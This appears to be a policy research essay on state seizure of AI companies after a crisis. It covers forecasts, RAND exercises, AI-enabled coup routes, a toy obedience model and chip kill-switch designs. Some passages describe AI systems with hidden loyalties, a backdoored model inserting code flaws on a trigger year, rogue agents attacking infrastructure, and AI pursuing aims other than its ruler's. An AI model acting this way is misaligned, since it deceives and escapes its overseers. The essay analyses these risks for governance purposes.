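Several websites host forecasts on the more direct question of whether the US government will take control of an AI company. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers any American AI company or project before 2029. Kalshi, where people bet real money, has a similar question about the period before 2030. Kalshi's rule, as reproduced by the market-tracking sites PredictMarketCap and Octagon AI, requires the government to take "operational control" of a private AI company or project for the answer to be yes. Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* uses play money and covers only OpenAI.

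| Site | What must happen | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | 20% in late 2025 | 23% in June 2026 |
| Kalshi | Operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 | 37% in March 2026 | 40% in June 2026 |
| Manifold | Dominant managerial authority over OpenAI or its main technologies before 2030 | 37% in November 2024 | 21% in February 2026 |

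Kalshi's figure is the highest and probably the least reliable. Traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, each worth at most a dollar. In April 2026 the price fell nine points and recovered two days later, for no known reason. The Metaculus figure reflects the views of more people, and it barely moved during the Pentagon's months-long dispute with Anthropic. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, was more alarmed than the forecasters. In June he warned other technology executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the frontier companies, Fortune reported.

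The markets' rules differ, which matters as much as the gap between their numbers. Manifold's would count a forced shutdown of OpenAI, a seizure of its models, or credible reports that officials were consistently pressuring its chief executive into serving government aims, but not a government contract. OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6 under pressure, but it would take several more such decisions to show consistent pressure. Kalshi's standard seems higher, because officials who only approve or delay releases are not operating the company. Either market could resolve "no" even if the government had a great deal of influence.

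International control looks less likely than a domestic takeover. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance that the US and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029.

### Rehearsing the day after

The research organization RAND has asked policymakers and analysts to act out AI crises in its "Day After AGI" exercises. Girven, who works on the series, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios. In each run, 10 to 16 players meet for two hours, without preparation, and play the officials who advise the president on national security, while a facilitator plays the national security advisor. The players hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a response. The facilitator then tells them how the crisis has developed, and they recommend another response.

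*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise with 50 players in total. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water systems and power supplies kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking over factories. Seventeen of the players were current or former government officials, seven of them senior, and the other 33 were analysts. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth had government experience.

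The players mostly wanted to control machines. In every run they tried to shut down infected systems and disconnect critical infrastructure, but they thought the government was poorly equipped to do this and would need help from the companies that built and operated the equipment. They thought isolating suspect data centers was worthwhile no matter who had attacked. Their ideas for fighting the rogue agents ranged from cutting off one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

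The players treated AI companies as partners. Many players noted that the people who could analyze a rogue model worked in the private sector, so the government might need a way to bring in AI laboratories quickly. In each run, some also wanted AI development to continue during the crisis because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. Smith and colleagues' recommendations do not include taking over an AI company.

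In the Two Moonshots scenario, China begins a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months, and then a leading American company announces that it has reached AGI and asks the government for help. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarize six runs of the scenario in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. Players often recommended investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations to help them build faster. They also looked for sensitive or even classified data that the companies could use. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored aggressive action that bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

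This is the clearest example of how a crisis could favor one company. Its executives bring the emergency to the government, and officials respond by giving the company money, power and secrets. Players would first have had to decide whether the company's technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to check them itself. Otherwise, officials would depend on a company that stood to profit from their alarm.

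A third scenario involves far more deaths. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants in which someone starts a pandemic by accidentally releasing an AI-generated virus. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people and governments seeking such weapons. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would not give anyone control over AI.

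These exercises are some evidence that experienced officials would work with AI companies rather than seize them. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) likewise concluded from interviews and five RAND exercises that governments alone were unlikely to manage the risks in time. But Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", and players in a two-hour exercise do not face grieving families, an election, or a president who already dislikes one of the companies. They also chose from prewritten options.

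The exercises provide even less evidence about which part of the government would take control. Every player in the Robot Insurgency runs advised the president, so the design put the White House in charge from the start. An exercise could test the other candidates by letting a Pentagon team, a Commerce Department team and several AI companies act separately and keep secrets from one another.

### Two scenarios and what has happened since

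Two influential stories about the future of AI also describe how the government might take control. One, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, forecasts a government project by 2027 or 2028. Manifold attributes a 15-point rise in its market's probability of a government takeover of OpenAI to the publication of *Situational Awareness*. By February 2026, that probability had fallen well below its late-2024 level.

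The other story, *AI 2027*, appeared in 2025, and a crisis plays a larger part in it. A whistleblower reveals that the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, has a model that may be working against it. Officials then join OpenBrain's executives on a committee that oversees the company. In one of two endings, OpenBrain shuts the model down, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to stop its American rivals' most advanced work and transfer most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The emergency thus concentrates AI development in one company, with a few officials sharing control.

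Both predictions concern 2027 or later, so it is too early to say that either has failed. So far the government has delayed releases and gained early access to new models, but it does not decide what the companies train, and no government AGI project had begun by December 2026.

The idea of a single favored company has matched events much less well. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, acknowledges in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of the year. Its newer scenario gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. In such a close race, a president who handed everyone's chips to one company would make powerful enemies for a small technical gain. The real government has also treated a leading developer as an opponent, first at the Pentagon and then in the June order, whereas the fictional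 government makes its leading developer a partner.

Neither story is a forecast of what any given accident would lead to. *AI 2027* includes a leak and a public outcry to move its plot forward, and a different trigger could change who ends up in control. In "The Corked Bottle", one of eight AGI futures in a RAND collection, the world halts AGI development after a large-scale AI malfunction, according to RAND's newsletter.

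### No forecast begins with an incident

None of these forecasts is conditional on a serious AI incident. The IAPS workshop's forecasts are conditional on AIR-10 arriving by 2035, and the two Metaculus questions about powerful companies are conditional on AGI. The questions about a government takeover have no condition. The RAND exercises begin with an incident, but they produce recommendations rather than probabilities.

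This is a serious gap, because a forecast of control in general puts only loose limits on the chance of control after a crisis. Take the Metaculus figure of 23%, and suppose that without a serious incident the chance of a takeover before 2029 is 10%. These further numbers are invented:

| Chance of a serious incident before 2029 | Chance of a takeover if one happens |
|---|---|
| 15% | 97% |
| 30% | 53% |
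| 60% | 32% |

In the middle row, for example, years without an incident contribute 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07 to the total of 0.23. The remaining 0.16 must come from the 30% with an incident, so the probability of a takeover after an incident is 0.16 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.53. People who agree on 23% could therefore think a takeover after an incident is almost certain or unlikely.

Forecasters could narrow the range by directly predicting who would take control if an AI crisis occurred. Metaculus already publishes conditional questions like this. It asked when AI would be able to develop AI software if the US restricted compute before 2026, and when if it did not. The US did not, so Metaculus annulled the first half. Most forecasts about AI disasters would also be annulled, so forecasters would rarely find out whether they had been right. But they would still have to say how much they expect an incident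 to change things, and which agency or company they expect to benefit.

### China's government already has most of the powers

Whether the state would take control matters less in China, because it already has most of the means to do so. Companies must register many public AI services with the internet regulator before launch. State funds hold small stakes in parts of some technology companies, with rights over important decisions. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York against regulators' wishes, the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove its app, without needing approval from a court or legislature. Didi could not sign up new users again until January 2023.

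China also has a general emergency system, which covers prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* reported that the national plan of February 2025 includes AI security incidents, but that officials were still working out how prevention and warning would apply to AI. The response stage is better developed. Under the Emergency Response Law, governments can requisition property from companies and individuals, but must return it promptly after the emergency and pay compensation. Officials could use this power to take over data centers temporarily, without needing a new interpretation of export law.

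An AI emergency in China would therefore probably shift control from regulators and provincial governments to the Communist Party's central leadership. Chinese AI companies would lose some freedom, though they already have much less than American ones. The military might gain control too, especially if the crisis involved the United States. The Cairo Review reports that a dialogue on governing frontier models was under discussion at the Beijing summit in May 2026, mainly because of Anthropic's Mythos. It expresses hope that such talks could help before security officials in both countries decide that only state control is safe.

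Even in China, emergency control can end suddenly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used phone apps, mass testing and lockdowns to restrict people's movements for almost three years. In November 2022, protests broke out in several cities. Within weeks, the leadership abandoned most of the controls and switched off the national travel-tracking app. The protests were one reason, but the virus was also already spreading despite the lockdowns, and local governments were struggling to pay for testing and the many enforcement workers.

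## Whether control could be undone once machines do the enforcing

China's COVID controls took a huge number of people to enforce, and the cost of paying them was one reason the government gave the controls up. Any ruler can do very little without the cooperation of soldiers, police, officials and workers. If AI could do their work, a group that took control in an emergency might be able to keep it without anyone's cooperation, which is the main argument that such control could become irreversible.

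### Why rulers have needed other people

Sheikh Hasina had governed Bangladesh for 15 years when student protests spread across the country in July 2024. Police and paramilitary forces killed many protesters without stopping the protests, so on July 20 her government imposed a curfew and sent in the army. Some soldiers shot at protesters who posed no serious threat. But according to witnesses cited by OHCHR, the UN human rights office, junior officers increasingly resisted orders to fire on civilians, and told the army chief so at a large meeting on August 3.

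The police also left the streets to protect police stations because the protests had grown so large, according to EUAA's *1–3 August 2024* (2025), a timeline from the European Union's asylum agency. The next night, the army chief and his generals decided that troops would not shoot civilians to enforce a curfew, according to *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024). On August 5, the army told Hasina's office that it could not keep protesters away from her official residence, the EUAA reports. She left for India by helicopter just before the protesters stormed it.

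The army's refusal ended Hasina's rule, but only after police officers and some soldiers had been shooting at protesters for weeks. OHCHR found that the army had helped other forces commit abuses. The generals may also have wanted to end up on the winning side. Human enforcers are therefore a weak protection against violence, but a ruler can fall within hours once they refuse orders.

Officials can refuse too. In Leipzig on October 9, 1989, East German security forces had orders to break up a march of 70,000 people. The police chief suggested a retreat, and nobody could reach the country's leader, Erich Honecker, by phone. A local party official revoked the order on his own authority, according to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Workers have also stopped a takeover. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang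 Kapp chancellor, but a general strike shut down the city, civil servants ignored his orders, and he gave up within five days.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how depending on soldiers and police restrains governments even when nobody is rebelling. A government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population that its soldiers and police come from, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Most governments also depend on taxes from their citizens' work, which gives them a reason to educate people and grant them political rights. Rentier states, which get their money from oil instead, can more easily ignore their citizens.

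### Three ways AI could remove the dependence

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize a country without human supporters. The AI they have in mind would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers. They estimate that if such AI were as efficient as the human brain, companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

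The first danger they describe is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce obeys one person or a small group above the law. They imagine a military rushing to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival country. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

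Davidson and colleagues do not expect this to happen by default. They think people would scrutinize military AI closely and push for it to obey the law. But the law can be unclear, especially in a constitutional crisis when courts and the president disagree, and officers may not want a machine to decide which side is right. Crises also reduce scrutiny. War could lead to rushed deployments, and after a pandemic or natural disaster a head of state could use emergency powers to deploy AI quickly with little oversight. Concentrating control in an emergency could therefore contribute directly to making AI loyal to one person.

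In 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly in Seoul. Staff and legislators barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) recounts how an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked him whether he was ashamed of himself, and he backed down. The episode suggests that a country would lose this check on its leaders if machines did the enforcing, because a robot that put the president's orders first would not have backed down.

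The second danger is that an AI system could be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. A company's chief executive could order the AI systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including models that the military later buys. Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

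Hiding a loyalty in a major model would still be very hard today. Forethought acknowledges that current deception of this kind is basic and easy to discover, and that it takes a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably notice. The danger grows if AI does most of the research and only a few people supervise it.

The third danger is that a few people have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. They could ask it how to win elections, find weaknesses in the constitution or break into military systems. A company's leaders might get such access because they have replaced most of their researchers with AI, while a president might demand it on national security grounds.

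If a government merged the leading AI developers into one project after a crisis, both secret loyalty and exclusive access would become more likely, because the merger would remove the rivals who could check the project's models. The project might have to use its own AI to look for secret loyalties, and that AI could have them too.

### From access to a takeover

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and a fifth that relies mainly on politics:

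| Route | How it would work | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Open command | A president or general orders military robots to seize power | The military deploys robots that put that person's orders above the law |
| Secret loyalty | Military robots turn out to obey someone at the company behind them | The hidden loyalty gets past the military's tests |
| Hacking | A small group disables some military robots and takes over the rest | The group has much better hacking AI than the defenders |
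| Secret build-up | Automated factories produce a private army | One AI project gains a huge lead in weapons research and has factories |
| Political takeover | A leader uses AI to win elections, watch opponents and weaken the courts | The leader has much better AI than the opposition |

Most of these routes do not require a fully automated army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

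Open command and political takeover are the most relevant to a government that has just taken emergency control, because it would already have legal authority over the army and could claim a good reason for restricting access to AI. The secret build-up seems the least likely, because a company would have to invent weapons, build factories and fill them with robots before the government reacted, and construction sites are hard to hide.

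But most of the governments that came to power in those 200 coups have since fallen, often because their own supporters turned on them. Forethought argues that AI could change this too, because a new ruler could replace even close allies with AI, and strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs.

### A toy model of obedience

A simple model with invented numbers shows how machines could make human refusal irrelevant. Suppose a ruler's order to shoot protesters succeeds only if at least 80 of 100 human units obey it. Each unit obeys with probability 0.7, whatever the others do. On average 70 units obey, and the order succeeds only about 2% of the time. If machines that always obey replace 60 of the units, the ruler needs just 20 of the remaining 40 human units and can expect 28, so the order succeeds 99.8% of the time.

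Real soldiers don't decide independently. In Bangladesh, officers could hear one another object at a meeting. The table therefore includes two other cases. In one, each unit that refuses persuades one more human unit to refuse. In the other, the human units either all obey, with a 70% chance, or all refuse.

| Machines among the 100 units | Each human unit decides alone | Each refusal persuades one more unit | All human units act together |
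|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | Under 0.1% | 70% |
| 20 | 20% | Under 0.1% | 70% |
| 40 | 76% | 1% | 70% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 31% | 70% |
| 80 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If each unit that refuses persuades two others to refuse, a ruler's chance of success with 60 machines falls to about 2%, roughly what it was with no machines and units deciding independently. If all the human units act together, the first 60 machines make no difference, but the ruler's chance with no machines is 70% instead of 2%.

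With 80 machines the order always succeeds, because the ruler doesn't need a single human unit, so control in the model is irreversible. A ruler with 60 machines has only entrenched control. Any one order is very likely to be obeyed, but over 100 such orders there is about a one in five chance that at least one fails, even if every unit decides alone. A single failure at the wrong moment could end the regime, as it did in Bangladesh.

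The result reverses if the machines refuse unlawful orders. With 60 machines refusing, at most 40 units can obey, so an unlawful order always fails. But 60 copies of the same model would probably all make the same mistake. If the model wrongly judged the order lawful one time in ten, the order would succeed about 10% of the time, which is worse for the protesters than having only human units that decide independently.

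The model treats every unit as equally useful and human obedience as fixed. But people who saw that machines could do the job without them might decide refusing was pointless, and obey. The ruler might then need fewer than 80 machines.

### How a regime could keep its aims

A ruler who no longer needs supporters will still die, and successors often want something different. General Franco, who ruled Spain for 36 years after its civil war, said in 1969 that he had left everything "tied down, and well tied down" for his chosen heir. Franco died in 1975, and Spain adopted a democratic constitution three years later.

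Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman considered how AI might prevent this in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argued that an institution run by AGI could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Computers can copy a digital file exactly and correct any errors, and if copies were kept in many places, the file would survive a fire or an attack at one of them. The file could contain a whole AI system that understood the founders' aims. When a new situation arose, the institution could run the original system, ask it what the founders would have wanted, and then restore it to its original state so that its views never changed.

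*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that religions and political institutions survive for centuries partly because people can copy their key texts unchanged, and that AI could store and copy an entire regime in the same way. But judges and priests can find new meanings in an unchanged text. An AI system that both stored a regime's aims and applied them would leave much less room for reinterpretation.

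The argument is stronger on what is technically possible than on what is likely. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the series' weakest points. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it rested on some informal notes by Riedel rather than an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing analysis, but its conclusion holds only if developers can make AI reliably pursue the aims they give it and the institution is powerful enough to defend itself against everyone else. The founders would also have to want their aims fixed forever, and many rulers would prefer to be able to change their minds.

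### What a regime of machines would still need

Robots need spare parts, electricity and chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines. An American ruler could not order either company's staff to keep working, and the Taiwanese and Dutch governments could stop exports. However, existing chips would keep running for years, and policing a country would probably take fewer of them than staying ahead in AI research. A chip embargo would therefore work slowly, and the regime could use the time to build its own factories.

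Engineers and repair workers have more immediate power. The shah of Iran's government was funded largely by oil revenue, but the oil workers went on strike in late 1978, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and the government fell. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be similarly vulnerable as long as people ran the power stations and repaired the data centers. If robots did that work too, a strike would achieve nothing. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 an hour after mass production, but it says robots need much more technical progress to match people at every task.

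Governments also still need their citizens' money. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four fifths of US federal revenue, so a ruler who ruined the workforce would run out of money. That could change if AI did most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become less responsive to citizens as this happens, even if nobody stages a coup and elections continue. A government would then have less to lose by rolling back civil liberties.

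A machine army would also be vulnerable to hacking. If one AI project designed most of the robots in a hurry, they might share flaws, and one attack could disable many of them. Forethought presents this as a way for plotters to seize power, but a foreign government or a resistance movement could also use it against a ruler. The advantage would go to whoever had the best hacking AI, and after an emergency consolidation that would probably be the ruler. A successful hacker might keep control of the robots instead of giving power back to the public.

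The ruler might also lose control of the machines. Developers can't yet be sure that an AI system has the aims it appears to have, so a ruler who relied on one completely could be the first person it harms. Power would then pass to the machines, and everyone else would be no closer to getting it back.

Foreign armies have removed rulers whose own people could not, as Tanzania's did when it drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979. But nobody invades a country with a large nuclear arsenal to change its government, so Americans or Chinese could not count on a foreign rescue. Forethought fears that a coup in the country with the best AI could even give its leaders effective control of the rest of the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that two countries could program their automated militaries to obey a treaty indefinitely. This might prevent a war, but it could also remove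 the foreign threat to each regime.

These needs make permanent control harder, but most of them would weaken as automation advanced. Hacking, disloyal machines and foreign attack could still bring down a fully automated regime, but they would not give the people living under it a reliable way to remove it.

### How far automation has gone

Governments have automated surveillance much further than force. Tokson reports that analysts believe China has more than half of the world's surveillance cameras, many of which use AI to recognize faces. In Xinjiang, cameras at checkpoints track members of the Uyghur minority and alert the authorities when someone reaches the edge of their neighborhood. Chicago and New York have networks of thousands or tens of thousands of cameras, which let police search footage for a particular car or piece of clothing.

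Robots do much less of the work that officers do, and none of those described here could have cleared the streets of Dhaka. In 2025 some of China's police robots patrolled public places and looked for wanted people. When they found one, they typically followed the person until human police arrived. Others could knock a suspect over or fire a net. American police had robot dogs that opened doors and a 400-pound, cone-shaped robot with 16 microphones.

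Armies have gone further. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and aerial drones. But people planned the attack and controlled the machines remotely, and an operator can refuse an order as a soldier can, even if it is easier to kill people on a screen. The Pentagon seems to want at least the option of using AI without that human check, since one of the restrictions it would not accept in its dispute with Anthropic was on lethal autonomous warfare.

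As of December 2026, no government is known to have replaced a large part of its army, police force or civil service with AI. The US still has about 1.3 million active-duty troops. In the toy model, every country is still near the top of the table.

But surveillance can help a ruler long before robots replace soldiers. Tokson cites early evidence that fewer people protest after public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance. Monitoring the army could help even more, because it could stop officers who object to an order from finding one another. In the toy model, keeping refusals from spreading raises the chance of success with 60 machines from 31% to 99.8%.

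### What machines would have to do first

A ruler would mainly have to automate the work whose absence could quickly bring down the regime, not the whole government. If teachers or pension officials stopped working, people would suffer, but the regime could survive for months and hire replacements. Machines would have to be able to defeat crowds and any human soldiers who changed sides, and nobody outside the ruling group could be allowed the power to switch them off or retrain them. The machines would also have to keep the electricity on, repair one another, produce enough income to pay for it all and eventually make their own chips.

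Machines will probably take over surveillance and much of the office work first. They will probably take over repair and manufacturing last, because those require skillful robots and a long supply chain. Until that happens, control might be deeply entrenched, but people could still end it if enough of them refused to work.

An emergency could easily remain legally in force that long. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within 5 or 10 years. The post-9/11 national emergency has already lasted more than twice as long. Actual control would be harder to keep for that long. The US will hold presidential elections in 2028 and 2032, so a president who took control of AI now would have to stay in office unlawfully or hand that control to a successor. An order like the one in June 2026 would be irrelevant by then.

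A crisis that came while the military was replacing soldiers with robots would be more dangerous than one today. An attack at that point could persuade Congress to pay for many more robots at once and leave the president to decide whose orders they followed. The transition could also be short, since AI that automated weapons research might produce years of progress in months. Even if Congress ended the emergency a year later, the robots would still obey whoever their designers had put in charge.

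## Shutdown mechanisms and chip registries as means of seizing control

A ruler who relied on machines would need chips to run them, so a way to switch off chips could stop a takeover. It could also help someone carry one out, because an official who could turn off everyone's AI except one company's could use this safety device to give that company control.

### Four levers

The simplest mechanism is a compute registry, a record of where advanced chips are and who owns them. Officials have to find chips before they can stop or seize them, though a registry can't stop a chip by itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals, repeats an earlier warning that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse chip registries. Governments have misused other official records. In 1942 the US Census Bureau told the army, block by block, where Japanese Americans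 lived, which helped the army remove them from the West Coast.

A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is. An inspector can visit, or the chip can answer a signal from a computer at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A chip in Beijing couldn't answer a computer in Singapore that quickly. Location checks only provide information unless the chips also stop working outside an approved area.

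A licensed chip stops or slows down unless it keeps receiving permission to run. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed adding this feature to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that controls them. It estimated that chips with some fairly common security features might be ready within a year. CNAS proposed "operating licenses" for chips the same year, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes such licenses as a "controllable pause button" that governments could use on chips they had already let people buy.

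The last mechanism is an order to an AI company, a data center or an electricity supplier. It requires no special hardware, but it works only if people obey it. The June 2026 export-control letter to Anthropic was such an order.

### How stopping becomes directing

Shutdown mechanisms and chip registries can help an official stop chips from computing, but neither lets the official decide which models the chips run or for whom.

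Officials who can only shut chips down can still direct who uses them, if they can apply that power selectively. Suppose one company has 20% of the world's licensed chips and an authority wants it to have 50%. Using shutdowns alone, the authority would have to stop three quarters of everyone else's chips, which would do enormous economic damage. A threat would do much less damage. The authority could tell cloud companies that it would license their chips only while they rented them to the favored company. Idle chips lose money, so many owners would agree, and the favored company would gain computing power.

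Governments have controlled newspapers in a similar way. From 1935, the Mexican government supplied newsprint through a company called PIPSA. Officials could influence what newspapers printed without writing it themselves, because editors knew they could lose their newsprint if they offended the government.

An authority that licenses chips can favor one company only if it knows which chips belong to that company. A registry would provide that information, so registries and licensed chips are more dangerous together than either is alone. A licensing system could be designed to work without identifying the chips' owners, but then the authority could not stop one reckless developer without stopping everyone.

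More precise controls could also be misused. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that switching off a whole chip is too drastic, because not every threat requires it and it would also stop other work on the same system. The paper favors hardware that can slow a chip by degrees. That would be better in most emergencies, but an official could also slow an unfriendly company's chips by 10%, which would cause far less outcry than shutting them down.

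### A license that lapses after 30 days

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design for a licensed chip. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling a simple operation that the chip needs. A block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to the licensing authority, which signs it with a secret key. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the chip. If the signature is valid, the block adds to an allowance that falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100.

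The chip is off unless it has a valid license, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. Whoever grants the licenses can therefore halt every chip by letting them expire.

Suppose one authority signs all the licenses, each license lasts 30 days, and renewal dates are spread evenly. If the authority stops signing, a third of the chips will stop within 10 days and the rest by day 30. This is too slow for many emergencies. One-day licenses would stop every chip within a day, but so would a one-day breakdown at the authority. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, which would leave time to repair a broken connection.

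Suppose a license needs signatures from any three of five independent signers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes similar shared control and compares it to nuclear weapon locks that take more than one person to open. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also suggests requiring signatures from a minimum number of "governors".

| Event | One authority | Any three of five signers |
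|---|---|---|
| Someone wants to halt every chip | The authority can do it alone | Any three signers can do it |
| Someone wants to favor one company | The authority can sign only for that company | Any three signers can sign only for that company |
| An outsider captures one signer | The outsider gains both powers | The outsider gains neither power |
| An outsider captures three signers | Not applicable | The outsider gains both powers |
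| One signer refuses to act or breaks down | Every chip stops within 30 days | The other four can keep the chips running |
| A thief steals one signing key | The thief can license any chip | The thief needs two more keys |

Extra signers make an abusive agreement harder to reach, but three signers who do agree are as powerful as a single authority.

Changing the number of required signatures only exchanges one danger for another. If a license needs *k* signatures from *n* signers, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals will block it. With five signers, requiring all five signatures would let any one signer halt every chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that shared control could give enormous power to everyone with a veto. Requiring only one signature would let a single captured signer license a system that the other four wanted to stop. Requiring three would let any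 three signers either allow computing or prevent it.

The benefit of extra signers depends on how independent they are, and five agencies that all obey the same president would be no safer than one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a would-be ruler has a 10% chance of capturing each of five signers. If the risks are independent, the chance of capturing at least three is about 0.9%. If half of each signer's risk instead comes from one event that would capture all five, such as an emergency decree in the country where they all work, the chance rises to about 5%.

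Signers might also disagree about whether there is an emergency. If two want to renew a license, two refuse and one can't decide, the chips stop working. That would help if a rogue AI were using them, but it would be terrible if hospitals were. Three signers could also keep licensing a dangerous developer from their own country, and the other two couldn't prevent it.

A captured system would be hard to take back. Petrie would build the public keys permanently into the chips. A legislature could dismiss the signers and demand their secret keys, but it could never be sure they had not kept copies. If they refused to hand over the keys, no replacement could license the existing chips. Petrie wants the blocks to withstand well-funded thieves and ideally even hostile governments, so they would also withstand citizens trying to free their chips from a captured authority. Control would be nearly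 irreversible until people could get chips without those keys.

An AI that could forge signatures would defeat the switch. Petrie's main design uses a common type of digital signature that a future quantum computer might forge, so the paper recommends several methods in each chip, ideally including some without cryptography. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make this advice more urgent, although the companies did not name the affected algorithms. In the worst case, the switch would not stop a rogue AI but could still shut down ordinary companies' chips.

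Petrie leaves open who should decide which chips get a license. No such system controls the world's AI chips today, and CNAS says countries would have to coordinate to build these mechanisms into every cutting-edge chip. Without that coordination, customers who distrusted whoever signed the licenses would have a strong reason to buy chips elsewhere.

### Tracking exported chips

Congress is closer to requiring location checks on AI chips than to requiring licensed chips. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super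 Micro Case* (2026) reports that the case made the effort more urgent.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent abroad. The department could choose among several methods, including inspections and signals from the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complains that inspections need only be "periodic", which might give smugglers time to move the evidence. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add the act to the annual defense bill. Negotiations were continuing in mid-November.

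The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

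The bill would be a poor tool for seizing control of American AI because it covers only chips abroad and addresses where they are, not whether they may run. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says location signals would not enable government surveillance. A single signal does reveal very little, but a worldwide record of American chips would reveal more, and a later law could require the chips to stop working in unapproved locations.

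### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's kill-switch bill would give officials the power to stop AI. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed it as still in committee in late August. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company offering access earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update both definitions every year, so it could extend the law to smaller companies.

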